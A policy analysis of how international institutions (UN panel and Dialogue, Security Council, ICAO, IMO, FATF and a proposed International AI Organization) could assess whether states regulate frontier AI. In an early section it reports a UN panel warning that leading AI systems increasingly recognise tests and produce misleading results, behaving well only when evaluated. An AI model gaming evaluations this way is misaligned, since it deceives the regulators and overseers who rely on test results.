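The UN General Assembly's expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its rules come from the Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it doesn't cover military AI.

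These rules almost entirely prevent the panel from judging a state. It has no right to question a government or see its files. It could report that few countries have the power to require a test before an AI model is released, if researchers had established this. But a grade on the Basel scale would amount to telling a government what to change.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Two members are American and two are Chinese. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. A group chosen this way could give credible advice on what an AI standard should cover, even if another body assessed compliance.

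The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report in July that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It called the institutions needed for independent assessments "embryonic". It warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. An authority could therefore receive a favourable report on a model that behaved well only because it had detected the test.

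The panel's latest brief, published the day before a UN summit on AI safety in November, is about building the capacity to evaluate AI, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). It covers testing in local languages, among other subjects. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). So even a country that only uses frontier models has reason to test them in its own languages, which the developer may have neglected to do.

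### A vote of 117 to 2

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's terms of reference without a vote in August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert's links with state institutions.

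The American delegate called the panel and the Assembly's other AI body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, in line with its support for UN work that helps developing countries. China has not yet shown that it would let a UN body judge China's own rules.

The vote showed that the Assembly can create an AI body against American wishes. That panel can work from published research, but an assessor that needed an American regulator's test reports could not do its work without Washington's help.

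### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together once a year for up to two days. Its co-chairs write a summary that does not bind any government. Participants may discuss safe AI systems and how to make national rules compatible, but the Dialogue's terms of reference contain no procedure for reviewing a country.

The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres said that 111 of them had never taken part in discussions on AI governance before. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). If the UN followed its members'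 priorities, it would probably offer them training long before it inspected them.

The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold consultations where governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms, which would be the natural time to propose a role in assessing states.

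### Bridgetown, November 2026

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The outgoing UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. States would also report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

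Testing and incident reporting are two of the three parts of the sample requirement. The third is a competent national authority, and Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, came close to this when he said the framework should help each country build its own means of assessing and managing risks (Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). But the proposal's independent oversight applies to models, and news reports of the summit mention no plan to check governments.

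The summit ended with a statement from its hosts, but no treaty and no firm promises of money. In his speech, Guterres had asked for a finished framework within a year. In their statement, the "call from Bridgetown", the hosts more cautiously asked states to begin discussions (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026)). Before the summit, Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected, but there is no evidence that either government made a commitment.

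Many poor countries would fail the third part of the requirement regardless of their laws. Gill noted that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing statement lists no donors.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments to be able to shut off the AI they buy, as a condition of purchase, and wants developers to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. A small country could write both demands into its contracts even if it could not interpret a model test, though a developer might decline to sell there.

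French President Emmanuel Macron suggested stronger pressure in a video message, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If enough large markets adopted this rule, developers would lose money by rejecting the principles. To put the same pressure on governments, those markets would also have to look at the laws in a developer's home country.

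The Assembly will next discuss the subject at an informal plenary on 15 December, meant to build support for the May Dialogue, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, call that choice critical. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and the United States and China can each veto a candidate.

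### What the Assembly could create by majority vote

Several governments already want rules similar to the sample requirement. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports on serious incidents. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, but the United States and China had not. Germany's foreign minister also asked the Assembly for tests before release and reporting of security flaws (ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026)).

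Singapore has proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. The Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, but the convention would bind only the states that joined it. Trump has made American membership unlikely. In his September speech to the Assembly, he ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

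The Assembly could also set up a review of every country without needing a treaty, as it did for human rights. In 2006 it created the Human Rights Council, over American opposition, and told it to review all UN members. Each government submits a report and answers questions from other states in a three-and-a-half-hour session. UN staff supplement the government's account with evidence from UN bodies and campaigners. The government then decides which of the other states' recommendations to accept.

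An AI review modelled on the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights would formally cover both main AI powers, the United States and China, and require each to explain its AI laws in public. But the examiners would be diplomats with little time and no access to confidential tests. A government could also reject the most important recommendation or refuse to take part, as the United States did when its human rights review was due in November 2025.

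In 2024, a UN advisory body considered a stronger institution but did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage. Guterres had appointed its 39 members the year before. Their final report led to the panel and the Dialogue. It also recommended a small AI office within the UN, which Guterres supported along with the report's other proposals (United Nations). The body thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Its report did not specify how to judge when that point had come, so governments can disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 show that it has.

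### Resolution 1540

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries. Treaties dealt mainly with governments' actions, and the Security Council wanted every state to control private suppliers and smugglers too. That April it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to international peace.

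The resolution gives every state three duties:

- It must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons.
- It must control the materials involved, by keeping account of them, guarding them and checking borders and exports.

These duties bind even states that never joined the weapons treaties. A committee of all 15 Council members follows up on compliance, with help from up to nine experts. The resolution called on each state to send a first report within six months. By 2016, 176 of 193 states had done so, and by 2022, 185 had. This is wide coverage for a programme with so few staff, but reaching it took 18 years, and a state can file a report without having effective controls.

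For each state, the experts use the reports and other official information to fill in a matrix, a table with hundreds of boxes. One box might record whether a law requires laboratories to secure dangerous pathogens, and another whether there are penalties for breaking that law. The committee publishes the matrix if the state agrees. It uses the matrices to identify gaps and arrange assistance, and states that they are not a tool for measuring compliance.

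It gives no grades, and its experts visit only countries that invite them. The United States was the first to do so, in 2011.

### The counter-terrorism assessments

The Council's other programme, on counter-terrorism, sends more people into the field. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires all states to criminalise terrorist financing, deny terrorists safe haven and freeze their assets. In 2004 it created the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, a permanent staff that assesses how countries apply these rules.

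| | Weapons materials | Counter-terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Resolution 1540 (2004) | Resolution 1373 (2001) and later resolutions |
| Staff | Up to nine experts | A permanent directorate |
| Main evidence | National reports and official documents | Questionnaires, official documents and interviews during visits |
| Visits | By invitation, and uncommon | With the state's consent, to more than 100 countries since 2005 |
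| Result | A matrix, published if the state agrees | A report with recommendations, published if the state agrees |
| Public grade | None | None |

The directorate's staff often bring specialists from other organisations, such as Interpol, on their visits. They meet prosecutors, border guards and financial investigators, so they can ask how officials use a law in practice. An AI assessor would need to do the same to find out whether an authority's staff can recognise a weak test.

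The programme also shows the danger of ordering states to pass laws against something the order doesn't define. Resolution 1373 contains no definition of terrorism, and human rights groups have long complained that some governments cite it to justify laws against their critics. Under an order to "test AI for safety", a government could similarly present a system for censoring chatbots as proof of compliance, and reviewers would have no agreed text to cite against it.

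### Could the Council impose the sample requirement?

The Security Council could order every state to meet all three parts of the requirement, but only if it first decided that frontier AI threatens international peace. The order would apply to the United States and China without a vote in Congress or ratification in Beijing. The IMF, the World Bank, the ITU, UNESCO and the OECD have no comparable power over states that don't consent.

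Resolution 1540 may already cover a small part of this. It requires controls on "related materials", which include technology that appears on a national control list and could help someone design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models to the American export-control list. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. If a government listed a model's weights because the model could help with biological weapons, there would be a good argument that the resolution required that government to guard them.

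Since 2016 the Council has also asked the committee to take note of how non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology. If all its members agreed, the committee could therefore start asking states about AI and biological weapons without a new mandate. It could not ask about cyberattacks or a developer losing control of its own model, because Resolution 1540 concerns only weapons of mass destruction.

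A wider order would suit many countries poorly. Some small states have struggled to write the controls that Resolution 1540 requires for equipment nobody there makes or trades, and they would have the same trouble with a law on testing frontier models. The Council could require states without a frontier AI developer only to report incidents and maintain a staffed office, which would also give its experts less to check.

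Even then, a matrix would record only that the laws and the office existed. Specialists using the counter-terrorism directorate's method would learn more, since they could interview the authority's staff. But a government could decline the visit, withhold files on unreleased models, or keep an unfavourable report private.

### The five vetoes

A Council resolution needs nine votes, and a vote against it by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States defeats it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore each block a binding AI standard. An abstention doesn't count as a veto, so a standard could pass without their support if neither voted against it. A party to a dispute must abstain on some proposals to settle it peacefully, but this rule doesn't cover binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Either country could therefore also veto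 any penalty aimed at itself.

After the resolution passed, the United States and China would both sit on the committee that monitored it. These committees decide by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own law fell short. In the OECD's bribery reviews, by contrast, the country under review can't block the report.

The veto can also end monitoring that the Council has already approved. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked compliance with sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost its main source of independent reports on breaches, and 11 countries later set up their own monitoring team. An AI committee with no expiry date would be safer from such a veto, because a permanent member would have to win a vote to close it.

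The veto does not apply to procedural votes, which makes it much easier for the Council to discuss AI. It first met on AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026)). In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

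The United States and China might both accept a binding Security Council resolution that required little of their own developers, such as one obliging all states to outlaw the use of AI to make biological weapons. Resolution 1540 was a similar bargain, since it did not restrict the five permanent members' own nuclear arsenals. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned the Council's right to legislate for the whole world before voting in favour. Most countries would have even more reason to object to a similar resolution on AI, because they would have to pass new laws while the states that host the leading developers exempted themselves from the hardest duties.

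## Aviation and shipping audits, and the proposal for a new AI organisation

The Security Council can order every state to pass a law, but its monitors don't publicly grade states. Two UN agencies have much less legal power but check states more thoroughly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how governments supervise aviation and publishes a percentage score for each, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits how they supervise shipping. Their treaties give them no general authority over AI. But *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses both as models for a new organisation that would certify how well governments regulate AI.

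### A safety audit in aviation

ICAO has 193 members, including the United States and China, and has audited both. Its standards supplement the 1944 Chicago Convention. National authorities apply these standards when they license pilots, certify airlines and inspect aircraft, and ICAO audits those authorities.

The auditors use the same several hundred protocol questions for every country. Each question refers to a standard and lists examples of suitable evidence. To check whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors, for instance, an auditor might look at staffing plans and training records. The questions cover eight audit areas: legislation, the authority's organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and airports.

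Before a visit, the government answers the questions itself and uploads its evidence. The auditors then interview officials and read a sample of files, such as the records behind an airline's certificate. They mark each answer satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. An unsatisfactory answer leads to a finding, and the government must submit a corrective plan that names a responsible office and a deadline. ICAO later checks whether the government has carried out the plan and updates the score:

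effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose a country faces 780 questions, of which 30 do not apply because it has no aircraft manufacturer. If 600 of the other 750 answers are satisfactory, it scores 80 percent. If it then corrects 45 of its 150 failures, its score rises to 86 percent.

Every question counts equally, so the score alone can hide a dangerous gap. ICAO deals with this by issuing a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic properly, even if its score is respectable. An AI audit would need a similar warning. A state that satisfied 18 of 20 questions on the sample requirement would score 90 percent, even if it had neither the power to order a test nor staff who could interpret the results.

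Like the OECD's tax forum, ICAO also monitors states between full reviews, and it can demand information about a particular part of their oversight.

### Why governments care about the result

ICAO's members can keep foreign aircraft out, though ICAO itself cannot ground an airline. Under the Chicago Convention, a country must recognise another country's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues point out that Chinese law contains the same condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) itself assesses foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards and can restrict airlines from countries that fall short. Usually these airlines may keep their existing US routes under closer inspection but may not add new ones.

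An ICAO safety warning can lead other countries to restrict a state's airlines. After ICAO identified a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, Japan, South Korea and China refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Thailand reissued its airlines' certificates under stricter checks, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

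The American programme began in 1992. ICAO started voluntary, confidential audits a few years later, made them universal in 1999, and eventually published summary results. So the United States, a powerful market, was already judging other countries when governments agreed to a common assessment. Countries that wanted to avoid a separate inspection by each trading partner had good reason to prefer a single ICAO audit.

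Weak authorities also receive help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. ICAO later declared its safety concern resolved.

It is hard to say how much safer the audits have made flying. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments signed the Chicago Convention, to 23 in 2019, although far more people now fly. But aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, and the universal audits cover only its last two decades.

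### Shipping audits and port inspections

The IMO has 176 members. Its audits were voluntary from 2006 and became mandatory in 2016, on a seven-year cycle. Auditors examine how a government supervises ships that fly its flag, inspects foreign ships in its ports and protects its coastal waters. As in aviation, the government must respond to the findings with a corrective plan.

The IMO, however, does not publish a score. The audited government receives the full report and decides whether to publish it, while the IMO circulates summaries of common problems without naming the countries. Trager and colleagues call the IMO a clearinghouse for information that governments use in enforcement. That description may fit some of its records, such as those on port security, but a port inspector usually can't consult the audit of a ship's flag state.

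Port inspectors collect their own evidence by checking the certificates and equipment of foreign ships that dock, and they can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults. Regional groups of port authorities share the results and publish how often they detain ships from each flag state. Inspectors then check ships from flag states with poor records more often, which delays the ships and costs their owners money. Inspectors apply the main safety conventions even to ships from states that never joined them, so a government can't exempt its ships by not joining.

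AI security institutes could do something similar. If several of them tested commercially available models and published the failures by country of origin, buyers would have evidence about the regulators in those countries. The institutes wouldn't need foreign governments' files. But they would learn nothing about unreleased models, and a country's record would mean little unless it had several developers.

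### Money laundering and the regional bodies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a body with few members can extend its reviews to most of the world. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has only about 40 members, including the United States and China. Nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. Unlike in the OECD's tax forum, these countries can take part in reviews without joining the FATF. Reviewers judge a country's laws against 40 recommendations and its results against 11 "immediate outcomes". The FATF then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks often check customers from those countries more closely. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure,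 so the rise in compliance does not establish that money laundering has fallen.

### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify jurisdictions based on how they regulate civilian AI. They exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence work. They argue that companies lead most frontier development and that arms control takes too long for civilian regulation to wait for it.

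A jurisdiction would have to adopt the international standards in its laws and be able to enforce them reliably. The IAIO would probably also judge results, as the FATF does. It would develop the standards with national regulators, companies and academics, so it would not be purely a conduit for rules that a club had already finished. As an illustration, the proposal describes three kinds of licence that governments could have to introduce:

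| Licence for | Example of a threshold | What the government would require |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP of training | Advance notice of the training method, data and hardware, a risk assessment by the developer or outside testers, and controls on access after release |
| A developer | Training above a set amount of computing | Secure systems, a record of compliance and care in sharing models |
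| A data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | A record of chip purchases, reports on customers that train frontier models, and no service for unlicensed developers |

The threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and would now cover many models that are far from the frontier. The proposal allows for changes as algorithms improve. Its data-centre licence would be useful in states that host large computing clusters but have no frontier developer. The three licences include no deadline for reporting incidents, so the IAIO would have to add one to cover the whole sample requirement.

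Small states could avoid building their own technical agency by asking the IAIO to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties. But the IAIO would then certify a state based partly on its own monitoring. The proposal reduces this conflict of interest by giving certification and monitoring to different parts of the organisation, though the same leadership would oversee both.

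Under the proposal, national regulators would deal directly with the leading developers, so that international staff would see fewer trade secrets. This protection is sensible, but it makes certification harder because assessors would need to see some real test reports.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could protect sensitive test results in the way that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, protects intelligence. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. It limited access to a few staff, punished breaches of confidentiality and let governments brief its director general privately. The IAIO could also accept a technical standard from a government that refused to explain the research behind it, although other states would have less reason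 to trust the standard. Trager and colleagues concede that governments would still withhold some information. For example, if a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, its government might not want a rival to learn of the method through the IAIO.

### Trade restrictions as the penalty

Certification would matter because participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to those jurisdictions.

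In the stronger version of the plan, a state could keep its certificate only if its own laws contained these restrictions. Suppose ten states have certificates and an eleventh fails its assessment. If enforcement were optional, each of the ten might keep trading with the eleventh and hope that the others would give up their own trade to punish it. Under the stronger version, a state that kept trading would risk its own certificate and its access to the other nine markets. Enforcement, which usually requires governments to cooperate, would then happen unless they cooperated to prevent it.

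This would take more political will at the start, and Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a few important markets could begin a chain of exits. The rule would therefore constrain a small country much more reliably than the United States.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by some of the same researchers (Trager, Kreps and Harack), summarises the plan for a wider audience. It suggests that a few major players could begin, and that their trade rules would then draw in other states. Latecomers could then complain, as developing countries did about the OECD's tax standard, that others had already written the rules.

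World trade law could allow such restrictions, according to the original proposal. The law permits measures that protect life, health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or covertly protect local industry. An import ban based on a fair international assessment would be easier to defend than one aimed at a rival. But how far existing trade agreements apply to AI is debatable, and a country that lost its certificate would have good reason to contest it.

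### The case for a new body

Trager and colleagues argue that national AI regulators are not enough because, without an international organisation, nobody could tell whether countries' rules matched or whether each country enforced them. They prefer their proposed International AI Organisation (IAIO) to an agency that would inspect all AI work itself and refer violations to the Security Council, because such referrals are slow and highly political.

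They are less certain that the IAIO should belong to the UN. The great powers wanted much the same things from the rules on aviation, but their interests in AI conflict more, so a UN agency might be hard to create or run. They also consider an independent non-profit and a partnership between governments and private groups. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, is a private non-profit founded without a treaty. It has worked effectively, but many governments complain that they have too little say in it.

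To keep powerful states involved, the IAIO could reserve seats on its board for those with the most advanced AI industries. The IAEA does this for ten countries with advanced nuclear technology. Other seats would go to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers.

These arguments support an independent assessor more than they rule out a new unit inside an existing institution. A private IAIO could start without a treaty, but it would still need the consent of the American and Chinese governments to see their regulators' files. The proposal called for a global summit, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. It cited the Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. Governments have held several AI summits since 2023, but none has created an IAIO.

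### From self-reports to inspections

Monitoring can be more or less intrusive than an ICAO audit. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe three degrees of it. The last column applies them to the sample requirement:

| Degree of monitoring | Existing example | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| States report on themselves | The Paris climate agreement | Whether a government says it has the powers and the staff |
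| Outsiders examine a state's rules and sometimes its enforcement | ICAO, the IMO and the FATF | Whether the powers exist and the authority uses them |
| Outsiders inspect facilities | The IAEA's checks on nuclear material | Whether a large data centre is training a model that nobody reported |

States find it harder to agree to more intrusive monitoring. The middle degree of monitoring is enough for most of the sample requirement, but it would not reliably uncover a secret training run that the national authority had missed or concealed. An inspection of the data centre might uncover one, but a government may fear that foreign inspectors would pass its secrets to a rival. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated checks could eventually monitor large training runs without revealing their content.

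Ho and colleagues are also more cautious than the IAIO proposal about what an international organisation could achieve, partly because standards take so long to write and a small club may struggle to recruit other states later. They do not insist on a new institution, since existing ones might do some of the work. To encourage states to participate, they suggest offering access to AI technology or computing, and they note that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they find them useful.

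### Stopping a model at the border

An aviation authority can refuse a plane permission to land, and a port inspector can detain a ship. But an AI company can sell access to a model abroad without sending anything through customs, as when a customer in Kenya types a question and receives an answer from a computer in Virginia.

Governments can block an uncertified model's website, forbid public agencies and large companies to use the model, or order banks to refuse payments to its developer. These measures would work best against a developer with local offices and major business customers. Individuals could often get around them by disguising their location.

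Copied weights are harder to deal with. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, people can run the model on their own computers. A country that later withdraws the developer's certificate can't recall those copies. Trager and colleagues note that running an advanced model takes much less computing than training it, so many more groups could use a copy than could build the original. A ban on exporting chips would do little to stop people from running the model on chips they already had.

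The import ban would also be hard to enforce on ordinary goods. It would cover products whose supply chains include uncertified AI, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers used such a model to design its brakes. Trager and colleagues discuss how certifiers track sustainable timber through each company that handles it, and mention techniques for marking digital files. Timber buyers can insist on paperwork at every step, but an equivalent paper trail for AI would be expensive and easy to falsify because software engineers may use several models in an afternoon and keep no record.

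The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods but predicts that export controls will adapt. It relies heavily on controls at the earlier, physical stage of AI development. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, so governments can license data centres and limit chip sales before there is a model to copy. Unlike an import ban, these measures would also reach unreleased models, such as those behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

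### Chips, inspectors and a treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops this reply. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible, but argues that the process that produces it is tangible because it needs expensive equipment and huge amounts of electricity. Many steps in making advanced chips each depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls each have six to 59 manufacturers. A country could not escape for long by stockpiling chips, because they soon become outdated.

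He proposes an International AI Agency to monitor companies and data centres, and a separate agreement to withhold the best chips from states that do not meet its standards. In his view, this is an important difference from the IAIO's models, because ICAO, the IMO and the FATF have no comparable agreement to limit the spread of technology supporting them. The IAIO's optional export controls would partly fill that gap.

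The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need large concentrations of advanced chips. Belfield says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers could spread training across many small sites. He also expects inspections to take a long time to arrange. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but did not have its model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s.

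Including China is the larger difficulty for a universal institution. Belfield thinks an agency made up of the United States and its allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of mutual hostility, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to American chip controls. Such an agency could inspect its members thoroughly but would leave out one of the two main AI powers. Allied control of the chip supply might push China to accept the standards, but it would also give China a strong reason to build its own supply.

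Other critics doubt that governments will create any new organisation or binding agreement soon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports their main reasons, which are economic and political rivalry, different approaches in the US, China and the EU, and the work of negotiating and ratifying a text. These critics would rather strengthen existing summits, standards bodies, AI institutes and international organisations. That would avoid the delay of founding an IAIO, but it would not settle who could tell a powerful government that it had failed to meet the standards.

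Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless recommend a treaty that would include the United States and China. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and risk management, overseen by a network of AI security institutes. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause its work. This goes further than the IAIO's certificates because it would let the network stop a particular model.

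Certifying individual AI systems would also depend heavily on tests, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own statement that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The IAIO would make a more modest judgement about whether a government has suitable rules and can enforce them. That is closer to what ICAO does, since a good audit of an aviation authority does not guarantee the safety of any particular flight.

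The treaty might still need audits of this kind. For security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. Airlines depend on a similar arrangement when a country accepts a foreign pilot's licence without re-examining the pilot. ICAO's audits help aviation authorities decide which countries' licences to trust, but AI institutes have no equivalent audits.

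## Whether any of them could carry standards written by a few AI powers

Suppose the United States and China, perhaps with a few allies, agreed on a text that contained the sample requirement and asked an existing institution to check it worldwide. Five things would have to happen:

1. The institution's governing body accepts the text as something its staff may assess.
2. Somebody turns the text into criteria and a grading scale.
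3. Assessors who understand the subject see the evidence, including confidential files.
4. The state agrees to the assessment and to publication of the result.
5. A poor result costs the state something.

In banking, the IMF and the World Bank manage the first three steps well but the last two only partly, because a country can decline to be graded or keep the report private, and a bad grade has consequences only if investors react to it. One institution doesn't have to do all five steps. A club can write the grading scale, and the penalty can come from large markets. But only an institution's own members can accept a text on its behalf, and only the assessed state can give access to its files.

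A brief search found no published proposal to give this task to the IMF or the World Bank. One may exist, but for now the case for or against either institution must be inferred from how they treat banking and other subjects. The most detailed published plans, by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield, would create a new body.

### Who votes on a text that most members did not write

| Body | How it accepts a text | What this means for a text by a few AI powers |
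|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank boards | Votes weighted mainly by economic size, though directors prefer consensus | Large economies could carry it against most of the membership |
| ITU | No state at the meeting may oppose a text that affects regulation | Any one of 194 states could stop it |
| UNESCO General Conference | One state, one vote, by simple majority for a recommendation | The authors would have to win over dozens of other governments, and the United States will soon have no vote |
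| UN General Assembly | One state, one vote, with two-thirds needed on the budget | The same, with a higher bar for anything expensive |
| OECD Council | Consensus of the 38 members | The United States could block it, and China has no vote |
| Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | The authors could bind everyone if Britain, France and Russia did not object |

The Security Council would be the quickest route to a binding standard if the main AI powers agreed, since nine governments could then bind 193, but the veto rules one out when they disagree. Weighted voting at the IMF also lets a few countries decide for the rest, though to a lesser degree. The G7 countries hold about 41 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent. With the support of South Korea and the Netherlands, they could together outvote about 180 other members. Many of those members borrow from the Fund and would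 suspect that they might one day have to meet the standard to get a loan.

The IMF and the World Bank have assessed countries against a small group's standards before, on terms their members set. In 2000 and 2001 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, blacklisted 23 countries and territories, none of which belonged to it. Many IMF and World Bank members did not want the two institutions to help enforce a blacklist. In 2002 the institutions' boards agreed to a one-year trial of assessments against the FATF's recommendations, on condition that the assessments were voluntary and cooperative and that the FATF began no new round of blacklisting during the trial. The boards made the assessments permanent in 2004.

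An AI club would probably face the same trade-off between acceptance and consequences. Members of a universal institution would have good reason to reject standards that came with a threat of import bans. They might readily accept standards with no threat attached, but a poor grade would then matter little. The FATF dealt with this by stopping its blacklisting while the institutions got used to the standard, then developing new lists later.

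Giving each state one vote would change the standards. Most UN members have no frontier developer, so strict testing duties would not burden them and might protect them. They would be more likely to object to duties that apply to them, such as paying for a staffed office. Amendments in the General Assembly or at UNESCO could therefore make the standards stricter for the AI powers that wrote them and more lenient for everyone else. These changes might well be an improvement, but the AI powers could lose interest in the standards as a result.

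A text adopted by consensus has the most authority, because no government can later claim it was outvoted. But a consensus rule also lets a government with no stake in frontier AI withhold its agreement until it wins a concession on some other subject. The tax forum doesn't let a single country block a report, and an AI forum could avoid this problem by applying the same rule to the standard itself.

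### Where the sample requirement would stop

The IMF and the World Bank would not accept the standards, because most of what they require falls outside the two institutions' mandates, except in banking and development projects. The ITU would not accept them either, since a single objection could block them and someone would almost certainly object.

UNESCO's members have already accepted AI as part of its work, and a majority of them could adopt a recommendation that included the requirement. But governments volunteer for its assessments on the understanding that they won't be graded, so UNESCO would fail at the second step.

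The General Assembly could create a review and even give it a grading scale. The review would fail for lack of evidence, because the Assembly could not make an American or Chinese regulator hand over test reports.

An OECD forum modelled on the tax reviews would make the most progress under present conditions, because it would start with a proven method of review. But it would stall without the consent of China and the United States, and neither seems likely to give it.

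The Security Council would fail at the acceptance step today. If both powers wanted a resolution, it would pass that step but fail at publication, because either power could block a finding against itself.

| Institution | Mandate | Universality | Technical competence | Leverage | First step it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Only AI risks to economic stability | Nearly all states, including both main AI powers | Strong on bank supervision, weak on model tests | Loans, which neither power needs, and publicity | Acceptance |
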